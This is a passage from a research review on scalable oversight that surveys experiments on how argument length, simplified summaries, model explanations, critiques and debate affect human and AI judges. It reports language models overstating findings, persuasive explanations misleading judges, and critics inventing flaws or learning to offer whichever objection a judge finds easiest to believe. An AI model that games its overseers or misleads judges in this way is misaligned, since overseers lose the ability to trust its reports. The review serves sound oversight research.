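The experiments suggest that moderate extra length makes true and false arguments more convincing by roughly similar amounts, but the direct evidence is limited. Steyvers and colleagues tested right and wrong answers from fairly weak models, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared true and false claims but not true and false conclusions. The texts were also short. An unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments wrote about 1,900 words over a whole conversation, far less than a long technical argument. A judge who runs out of time or can't follow the argument might react quite differently.

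Adding relevant material may help true arguments more than false ones. In Ecker's experiments, irrelevant counterarguments didn't reduce belief, so length alone doesn't seem to be enough. Someone who is right will usually have more relevant evidence, as the models of selective disclosure assume. But this helps only if the judge can recognise real evidence. A language model can produce relevant-sounding claims for either side, and listeners in the persuasion experiments mostly couldn't tell which ones were accurate.

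Length can change which argument wins even if it helps correct and wrong arguments equally. Suppose a judge compares a correct argument with a wrong one and picks whichever leaves the stronger impression. With a discriminability of 1.37, the judge picks the correct argument 83% of the time. Now suppose being longer strengthens any argument's impression by half a standard deviation, an amount chosen only for illustration.

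| Which argument is longer | Chance that the judge picks the correct one |
|---|---|
| Neither, or both equally | 83% |
| The correct one | 91% |
| The wrong one | 73% |

A judge who hears only one arguer can offset the effect of length by demanding more support before accepting a long argument. When two arguers compete, demanding more support from both doesn't change their ranking, so the judge would have to discount the longer argument or give both sides the same word limit. An equal limit removes the advantage of length, but it can hurt the correct side more if that side needs extra words to explain why a simple wrong argument fails.

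## What simplified versions lose when set against their originals

Cutting an argument to fit a word limit can change what it claims and how well it supports that claim. Researchers have studied these changes by comparing summaries, press releases and news stories with their sources and counting the differences.

### A claim made false and a claim left unsupported

Cutting a few words from a sentence can make it false. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, looked for exaggerated causal claims in health news, such as a story that says wine causes cancer when the research found only a correlation. The abstract reports that 81% of news stories made these claims "when press releases contained such exaggeration". Without the quoted words, the sentence would mean that 81% of all the stories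 did, when the actual figure was 39%.

Suppose an editor keeps those words but cuts the comparison that follows, the 18% rate for stories based on press releases without the exaggeration. The remaining text is true, but it no longer supports the abstract's conclusion that exaggeration in news is associated with exaggeration in press releases. The reader can't tell whether the rate is also 81% when the press release doesn't exaggerate.

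Cutting a qualifier is likely to cause a different error from cutting the support for a claim. Without its qualifier, a claim can become false, and a judge who trusts the evidence for the original may accept it. The councillor's sandbag argument has this problem, because the test showed only that the bridge holds a still load. The engineer's three steps leave out the support for a true claim, so a careful judge may reject it.

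Researchers who compare simplified versions with their originals mostly count claims that have become broader or more certain. These changes are hard to classify because the new claim may or may not be true.

### Summaries by language models

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten language models. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles. Coders classified a text's conclusions as generalised if they had at least one of three features:

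- a statement about a whole category with no indication of how many members it covers, such as "children like sweets"
- the present tense for a result, which extends it beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to act

They then compared each summary with its source. One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and it added a claim about safety that wasn't in that conclusion.

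Other changes seem much less serious. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a summary about weight-loss surgery, which also counted as an overgeneralisation. The rates therefore include some changes that would probably mislead few readers.

The table covers the 100 medical abstracts, of which 20% had generalised conclusions. The simple prompt contained only a request for a summary, and the accuracy prompt added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

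| Model | Generalised conclusions, simple prompt | Generalised conclusions, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Subtracting the 20% gives Peters and Chin-Yee's overall rate of overgeneralisation. For ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3, it ranged from 26% to 73%, depending on the model and prompt. For the Claude models, it never exceeded 20%. The errors mostly added generalisations rather than removing them. With the simple prompt, for example, ChatGPT-4o introduced generalised conclusions in 48 summaries and removed them in three.

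Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude, and roughly doubled their odds across all the abstract summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they didn't test this. Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0 instead of 0.7 seemed to help, lowering the odds by 76%.

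The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not reliably broader than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts, but the difference in frequency would be smaller. If 25% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, for example, that odds ratio would imply about 62% for the models, or about 2.5 times as many. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalised more often.

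### Newer models

More recent models still tend to make claims sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models, most of them small, reword single sentences. They used another model to judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain. Paraphrasing a scientific finding changed its certainty in 38% to 64% of cases, depending on the model, and rewriting it in newspaper style changed it in 44% to 75%. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

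In this experiment, four of the five models changed the certainty of sentences from radiology reports less often when simplifying them for patients than when only paraphrasing them, so simplifying was not the main problem. Across the models, certainty changed in 13% to 27% of simplified sentences and 24% to 38% of paraphrased ones. The newspaper style may distort certainty more because it favours phrases such as "scientists have discovered", which omit the "may". People agreed only weakly on which sentences sounded more certain, so the exact rates are uncertain.

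*Faithful by Design* (2026) also found that writing for lay readers did not greatly reduce faithfulness. It scored three models' summaries of clinical trials on six aspects of faithfulness. Scores were worst for unsupported claims, meaning statements that nobody could trace to the trial record. Summaries for patients did slightly worse on this aspect, but no audience consistently received more faithful summaries than the others.

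A model can also leave out a lot without distorting what it keeps. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers to questions about cancer research papers. The researchers counted 67 omissions in GPT-5's answers and 68 in Gemini's, but found no invented or distorted information in either set. Checking only for false statements would have missed these omissions.

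Combining many sources creates more opportunities to overstate. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven AI systems that search for documents and write reports. For each main conclusion, one AI agent gathered supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. On one set of questions, the share of conclusions that were materially too strong ranged from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares are rough, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's adverse scores in a sample.

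The systems rarely read the documents they cited, which caused part of the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results. The researchers then gave these two systems the full documents, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both.

| What the system received | Luna, conclusions too strong | Sonnet 5, conclusions too strong |
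|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Unlike the accuracy prompt in the 2025 study, instructions helped here. They helped most when the system had the evidence it needed to follow them. The best reports were 30% to 40% longer than the originals, so a judge would need more time to read them.

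A model that can recognise an overstatement may still write one. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models about 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. When Zyskind built a fixed answer from the model's own judgment and separate checks of the papers it cited, the figure rose to 95%. Someone overseeing such a model might learn more by asking it to check each claim separately than by asking for a careful summary.

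### Press releases and news

People also strengthen claims as they pass them on. Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading UK universities with the research papers they described and with 668 news stories. 40% of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper, and 33% made stronger causal claims. Among releases about research on animals, cells or simulations, 36% made stronger claims about humans than the paper did. Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' press releases.

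Press releases with exaggerated causal claims weren't clearly more likely to get news coverage. At least one news story followed 57% of them and 50% of the releases without such claims, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested cautious wording directly in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine UK press offices. They suggested edits to match the main claims to the evidence, such as changing "increases" to "may increase" when a study had found only a correlation. For some releases, they suggested a separate sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. Press offices could refuse either change.

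The randomised comparison found small effects. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had planned to align the release's claims with it, and 52% of the time otherwise. In both groups, 55% of releases received coverage. The trial was not very sensitive, because many offices had already become more cautious on their own and others rejected the suggestions.

The differences are larger when the releases are grouped by their final wording, though this comparison is no longer randomised. For observational studies, 64% of news stories made a cautious main claim when the release did, compared with 34% when it didn't. A separate caveat appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in about 1% otherwise. Releases with such statements received more coverage (66% against 52%).

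Four out of five stories therefore dropped a caveat that had its own sentence, while most kept a "may" that was part of the claim. Some journalists would have written "may" anyway, but writers who expect someone else to shorten their argument should probably put essential qualifiers inside the claim. Press offices seem able to change their habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported fewer overstated causal claims after the 2014 study, although other causes could have contributed.

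### From the text to the reader's verdict

All these counts measure changes to the text, which don't always change a reader's verdict. A doctor who reads that dulaglutide is effective may assume that the trial tested particular doses on particular patients, and so reach the same decision as after reading the full conclusion. A reader without that background may not make this assumption and may decide differently.

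Some evidence suggests that readers differ in how they interpret broad claims. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence research conclusions in different wordings. Laypeople thought that broad statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" applied to more people, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings, which is a reason for caution about using a language model as the judge. However, participants only rated single sentences and did not have to decide whether a claim was true.

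The comparisons also use the source as the standard, but the source can be wrong. Sumner and colleagues point out that many journal articles already contain exaggerated claims. A summary would pass if it faithfully repeated an overstated conclusion and fail if it correctly broadened the source's conclusion. Measuring judge accuracy would require verdicts on both true and false claims, as with the experiments on plain wording.

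### When a simplification blocks the correct account

*Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes errors that medical students kept after learning a simplified version of a subject, including one about why hearts fail.

Students often learn about muscle from skeletal muscle, the kind that moves the limbs, because it is simpler and more familiar than heart muscle. As a single fibre is stretched, it pulls harder up to a plateau, and then more weakly. The whole heart likewise pumps more blood as it fills, up to a plateau, but in a living heart physical limits stop the fibres from reaching the lengths at which their pull would weaken.

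Many students, and some doctors and textbook writers, nonetheless assume that the heart's curve also falls at the end. This suggests a neat explanation of heart failure, in which the heart overfills, its fibres stretch too far and contract weakly, blood builds up, and the fibres stretch even more. Failing hearts are enlarged, which seems to confirm this explanation.

According to Spiro and colleagues, the story reverses cause and effect. The heart weakens because the processes that activate its muscle break down, and it becomes enlarged as a result of failing. Skeletal muscle fibres always work at full activation, so students can ignore activation and still understand them fairly well. But activation varies in heart muscle, so the simpler lesson leaves out the factor that explains the disease.

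Pointing out one mistake may not be enough to correct the belief. Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991), in *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*, trace the belief to four smaller misconceptions that make each other more plausible. For example, a student who thinks all muscle works alike has no reason to consider activation, and so sees no alternative to overstretching as an explanation.

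Spiro and colleagues report that students tended to retain the simple analogy even when teachers or textbooks had explained its limits. They recommend adding a second analogy that is right where the first one misleads. They don't object to simplifying for beginners, especially those who won't study the subject further.

This research provides better evidence of the students' errors than of their causes. The researchers identified the misconceptions through open-ended discussions with students, and the 1988 paper gives no figures for how common each one was. They also had no comparison group that had learned the full account from the start, so some students might have made the same mistakes even without the simplified version. Feltovich and colleagues attribute the errors partly to teaching and partly to a general tendency to simplify, which they call the "reductive bias".

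If the engineer points out that the sandbags were lying still, a mayor who has the sandbag test in mind may likewise dismiss this as a technicality. The engineer might do better to add a second picture, such as a child on a swing who goes higher with each small, well-timed push.

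## Experiments with one explanation or one critique

Some researchers have tested whether an argument helps a judge, using questions to which they already knew the answers. They show the judge an answer alone, then the same answer with a paragraph in its favour, and count how many right and wrong answers the judge accepts each time. Others have added a critique of the answer, which has sometimes helped weak judges much more than the supporting paragraph did.

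### Plausible explanations and AI judges

Cai and colleagues tested 14 AI judges. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. The proposed answers were right for 84 questions and wrong for 96. The table gives average rates across the judges.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in threshold ($c$) |
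|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 |

Plain justifications misled the judges about as much as deliberately persuasive arguments did, although the persuasive ones used 41 techniques, including threats. Arguments that AI raters scored as more rhetorical were no more effective than the others.

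On average, nearly all of this was a shift in the acceptance threshold. Discriminability rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Accuracy on the 180 questions fell only slightly, from 58.3% to about 56.5%. If 90% of the answers had been right and the rejection rates had stayed the same, a plain justification would have raised accuracy from 73% to 82%.

The judges paid some attention to the content of the explanations. When Cai and colleagues attached an explanation from a different question, the threshold rose by 0.95 and the judges' rejection rate for correct answers rose by 31 percentage points. Generic text with no relevant content raised the threshold by only 0.08. The judges seem to have checked whether the explanation supported the answer without checking carefully enough whether the image supported the explanation.

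Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when those answers were shown again with a plausible explanation. Knowing the subject protected judges only partly. On 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations. With plain justifications, Luna rejected 39% of wrong answers, up from 28%, and 17% of right answers, down from 23%, so it got useful information from them. However, explanations misled Luna on a second set of images.

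A stricter threshold should offset judges' leniency, and telling them to decide conservatively did help on average, as did telling them to answer the question themselves first. But the conservative instruction's effect on the rejection of wrong answers ranged from a 23-point gain for one judge to a one-point loss for another, so anyone who relies on it needs to test it on the judge they are using.

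Cai and colleagues also tried directing the judge's attention by drawing a red box around the object that the answer named. On the second set of images, judges rejected 73% of wrong answers that came alone, 57.5% of those with a plain justification, and 50% when the box was drawn. Directing a judge to one place can therefore make verdicts worse when the place is chosen to fit the answer.

### Explanations and human judges

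Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar problem with people. They asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true or false. Half the claims were false, and their writers had tried to make them all hard to judge. One group saw only the claim. Three other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a short GPT-3.5 explanation based on those passages, or both. A fifth group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

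The single explanation's verdict was correct for 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for claims where that verdict was correct and claims where it was not, including for groups that never saw the explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
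| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with the claim alone. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But people who always copied the explanation's verdict would have been right 78% of the time.

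Based on the rates in the table, the explanation helps the judge more than the passages do only if the model is right on more than about 70% of claims. This is a problem for oversight, because a judge who doesn't know how often the model is right can't tell which kind of help to ask for.

Showing people explanations for both sides removed much of the over-reliance, but also much of the benefit of a correct explanation. Calculated from the same rates, people who saw both explanations were right on about 69% of the claims. They had to choose between two arguments, and GPT-3.5 could often invent a convincing case for the wrong one. Full debates between two models give each side a chance to expose what the other has made up.

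When people did resist a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave those same places of death and burial. A reader can catch this without knowing anything about Hughes. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues.

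A larger experiment with a newer model, GPT-4o, also found that reliance increased but accuracy did not. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw the model's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

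People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of this extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but found no reliable difference in accuracy between any of the groups. Extremely persuasive explanations mainly made people slower to decide.

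### Explanations of unreliable forecasts

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges of a program that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. The judges saw the forecast, the data behind it and figures showing how much each input had contributed. In some conditions they also saw a written explanation of those figures, of a kind rated highly for clarity and plausibility in earlier work. Across five tasks, these explanations never reliably improved the judges' accuracy.

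In one task, the judges estimated how large the forecast's error was. They were right 45% of the time without a written account, 48% with the correct account and 46% with an account of a different week. Either account raised their confidence slightly, though the rise was only borderline significant for the mismatched one. Unlike the image judges, these judges didn't seem to be put off by mismatched text, perhaps because two weeks in the same household look so alike that the mismatch was harder to notice.

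The worst result came when the researchers corrupted the inputs to make the forecasts unreliable. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a written account and only 15% with one. The accounts described the corrupted figures faithfully, as though they made sense.

Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance. It also looks like another change in threshold, because the judges accepted more of the reliable forecasts too, 98% instead of 95%. By the formula introduced earlier, the judges' discriminability was about 1.1 with or without the written account.

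### Finding flaws and inventing them

An arguer can write a plausible paragraph for almost any answer, which may be why such paragraphs carry so little information. But a critic should have more trouble finding something wrong when the answer is right.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) and *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) provided early evidence that critiques written by models help people find flaws in summaries and in code, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. However, the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it wasn't obvious that critics would keep up as models improved.

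A critic that reports every suspicion will catch more real flaws and also raise more false alarms. Suppose a critic raises 20 objections to a correct proof, and a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly upholding each one. If the mistakes are independent, the judge will reject the proof 18% of the time.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) separate finding possible errors from checking them. One model divides a solution into smaller and smaller pieces and lists everything that might be wrong with each. A second model takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is serious, minor or imaginary. The system rejects the solution if the second model finds at least one serious error.

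Checking a named error seems to be much easier than judging a whole solution. The researchers measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen bad item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. gpt-oss-120b did so 68% of the time for whole solutions and 90% of the time for proposed errors. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, these rates correspond to discriminability values of about 0.7 and 1.8. The comparison isn't exact, because many of the proposed errors may have been easy to dismiss.

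The full system also did better than asking the same model to vote repeatedly on the whole solution. On a set of competition problems, when at most 5% of valid solutions could be wrongly rejected, the system rejected 70% of the invalid ones and voting rejected 38%. Training the second model to check errors raised the system's rate to 90%. On harder, research-level problems, the system rejected 58% of invalid solutions before that training and 62% after it, compared with 36% for voting.

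Invented errors remained a problem. When the researchers required that no valid solution be rejected, the untrained system could not reject any invalid solutions to the competition problems either. Presumably it was as confident about an invented error in some valid solution as about any real error.

### When a critique helps a weak judge

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports an experiment that tested which judges benefit from a critic. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A weaker model, the judge, saw the problem and the answer and decided whether the answer was right. In one condition, the strong model also defended its answer. In the other, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer.

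The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for identifying right answers and one for identifying wrong answers. A judge that accepts everything gets zero for wrong answers, so it can't get a high score just by being lenient. The researchers also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
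|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no reliable difference in the other two. The gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. The original prompt had urged scepticism, which made the judge reject many more right answers without catching many more wrong ones.

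In the three pairings that improved, the judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic therefore helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, which explanations had not clearly done for the image judges.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling whether an answer is right, and the judge must treat the critic's statement as a claim to check.

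In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but only three of them improved. In the two that didn't, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge. In the other three, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own, so a judge who just copied the critic would have done about as well.

This makes the result less reassuring for oversight. The experiment shows that judges can benefit from a good critic, but it hardly tests whether they could resist a misleading one, because nobody assigned the critics a false position to defend. Copying would work badly with a critic that had learned to mislead.

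One of the failures shows why the second condition might matter. A program gave the right result for every input except zero. The critic pointed this out, and the judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table that appeared to test the program. The row for zero relied on a special case that wasn't in the code, and the judge then confidently dismissed the correct objection.

The two conditions are a hypothesis, because the experiment had only five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either one would be enough alone. The judges that checked more were also generally more capable, so some other ability could explain the difference.

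### How long a useful objection has to be

In one of the successful cases, the program had to build a tree with $n$ points whose subtree sizes added up to a given number $s$, or report that this was impossible. A tree is a branching network that starts from a single root, and a point's subtree is that point and everything that branches off below it.

The smallest possible total comes from attaching every other point directly to the root. The root's subtree then has size $n$ and the other $n-1$ subtrees have size 1, so the total is

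$$n + (n-1) = 2n-1 .$$

The proposed program ruled out only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found that they worked and accepted the program. The critic stated the correct minimum and gave a failing case, $n=3$ and $s=3$, where the program would attempt the task even though the smallest possible total is 5. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, followed the program through this case and rejected the program.

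The critic only had to give the judge one thing to check that would settle the matter, without having to write a better program or explain the whole problem.

Further argument had no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a version that stopped after the critic's first statement. In the three pairings that improved, the judges reached the same verdict in both versions 94% to 99% of the time. Defending the answer at greater length didn't help either, and adding a second independent advocate did not close the gap on the programming problems. However, nobody trained the models to use later rounds well, and such training might make those rounds more useful.

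These results suggest that a useful objection can be very short, but they are weaker evidence of how short a useful defence can be. A single input can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right. A word limit may therefore hinder a critic much less than it hinders someone defending a long correct argument.

The engineer might do better to criticise the councillor's argument than to compress ten steps into three. The engineer could say, "The sandbags were lying still. Have twenty people walk in step across the middle and watch the deck." This criticism takes two sentences and requires no knowledge of resonance. It wouldn't prove that 200 people are unsafe, but it would show the mayor what the sandbag test had missed.

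A short objection works only if there is a decisive flaw and the critic can find it. An obfuscated argument has no flaw the critic can name, and a weak research plan may have a dozen small problems, none of them decisive. Elasky and colleagues used code and puzzles because the answers are clearly right or wrong, and the researchers don't claim the same method would work for research plans.

### Proofs with missing steps

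Judges may also fail to notice what an argument leaves out. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b check whether the reasoning in models' solutions to competition mathematics problems was complete. The checker had the correct final answer.

The researchers tested the checker's reliability by comparing its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, and examining the 17 disagreements by hand. The checker was wrong in 13 of them, and in 10 of those it had passed a solution that omitted an important step. The true number of errors may be higher, because this method misses mistakes that both models made.

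Most of the ten incomplete solutions used an approach that could plausibly have led to a correct proof. A judge could easily fill in a missing step without noticing, especially after seeing the right final answer. That is harmless if the arguer could have supplied the step, but the text alone doesn't show whether it could.

When asked for shorter proofs, models more often skipped difficult steps or asserted them without proof. The share of problems a model solved correctly and completely fell by a median of 5.5 percentage points with a mild request for brevity and 10.9 points with a strong one. The largest drop with the strong request was 31.7 points. The same checker decided which solutions were complete, and its usual mistake was to miss such gaps, so the real losses could be larger.

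Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct proofs were about 3.5 times as long as they needed to be, judging by how far another model could compress them without changing the argument. About 94% of the compressed proofs were valid. Editing a finished proof may be safer than asking for a short one from the start, because the editor can see every step before deciding what to cut, but Petrov and colleagues didn't compare the two directly.

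Brevity is also a poor guide to which proof is right, so a judge who prefers the simpler of two proofs could often choose the wrong one. The researchers normally compared the style of correct solutions only. When they included incorrect ones, the most accurate models generally scored worse for conciseness and simplicity, because they were compared with wrong solutions that were often very simple.

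Human graders can deal with gaps by making the arguer responsible for filling them. The grading instructions in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs written by language models, allow a solution to skip a step that follows easily. But if a solution calls a step trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious, graders should assume that the model can't prove it. This rule protects graders from bluffing, but an arguer with a complete proof can lose marks by cutting a step they could easily have supplied.

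### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can reach the correct verdict without understanding what is wrong with an argument. Suppose the mayor rightly rejects the councillor's argument, but only because the sandbags looked lighter than 20 tonnes. If the councillor comes back the next day with a receipt showing that they weigh 20 tonnes, the mayor will have no objection left.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments on scalable oversight record only whether the judge's verdict was right. A method that helps judges reach good verdicts through superficial clues might fail on harder problems, where those clues no longer work. The researchers therefore collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, with expert notes on what was wrong with the flawed ones. They tested whether models could recognise a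 flawed solution and explain why it was flawed.

On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but it was worse at identifying the error. If the experiment had recorded only verdicts, the three models would have scored about the same.

The hardest cases were arguments with a correct conclusion about whether a computer program worked but a faulty explanation. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these cases, and human experts did so in 26%. In a related set of arguments with wrong conclusions, the figures were 77% and 60%. People and models seem to check an argument less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. However, the experts often disagreed about what the faults were, so some of the low scores may reflect unclear cases.

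This is a particular problem for critiques used to train AI systems. A critic rewarded whenever the judge correctly rejects an answer will earn as much for inventing a flaw as for naming the real one. Over time it could learn to make whichever objection the judge finds easiest to believe.

A critic can also find a genuine error in the reasoning behind a correct answer, and a judge who rejects the answer because of that error will be wrong. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, even on recent problems they were unlikely to have seen in training. They suggest grading the steps as well as the answer, so that a critic who finds a faulty step succeeds even when the final answer is right.

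## Experiments with debate before weak judges

A single critique can expose a wrong argument, but it helps less when someone has shortened a correct one. The engineer may not realise that the missing step about still loads matters until the councillor brings up the sandbags. A debate with several turns lets the engineer put the step back, because each side can open with a short case and use its remaining words to address whatever the other side disputes.

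The councillor has no reason to repair the engineer's argument, so this works only if the engineer notices which omission matters and has room to fix it. Researchers have rarely tested that directly, but they have tested how accurate judges are when each of two sides can show them very little. The results depend heavily on what the judges could see at the start.

### Short debates about long stories

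Several experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 16 judges hard questions from this set, each with one right and one wrong answer. The judges had up to five minutes to search the story, and they always saw short extracts that writers had chosen to support each answer. For some questions, they also read an argument for each answer, then a counter-argument to each argument.

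The judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with the extracts alone, 72.8% after reading the arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Differences this small could be due to chance. The arguments also made no reliable difference when the researchers encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer pointed out that the ship's masters want the captives undamaged, and called this typical of bounty hunters. The other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge can confirm this by searching the full story but not by reading an extract, since the rest of the story might mention them.

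*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used questions from the same set but hid the story from the judges. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. They could write at most 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. Judges decided when to stop the debate and lost a little of their score for each extra round.

Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, even though debates ended sooner, after 2.7 rounds on average instead of four, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% instead of 5.8%. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't, so debaters need less evidence for each claim.

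In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results with AI debaters, who had three turns of at most 150 words each. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The researchers also made debaters and consultants more persuasive by generating many drafts and choosing the most convincing one. This made AI judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

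These experiments are the best evidence that judges can stay accurate with shortened arguments when an opponent argues the other side. Each debater had to reduce a story of roughly 5,000 words to 450 or fewer, and human judges still chose the right answer nearly nine times out of ten.

Most of the remaining mistakes began with the honest side. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in the human debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 67% of those in the debates between AI models, the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly. The engineer made the same kind of mistake by cutting the step about still loads, and having an opponent doesn't prevent it. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in the human debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

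### How hiding the text changes the test

The story experiments differ more in how well judges did without arguments than in how well they did with them.

| Experiment | What the judge could see | Accuracy without arguments | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
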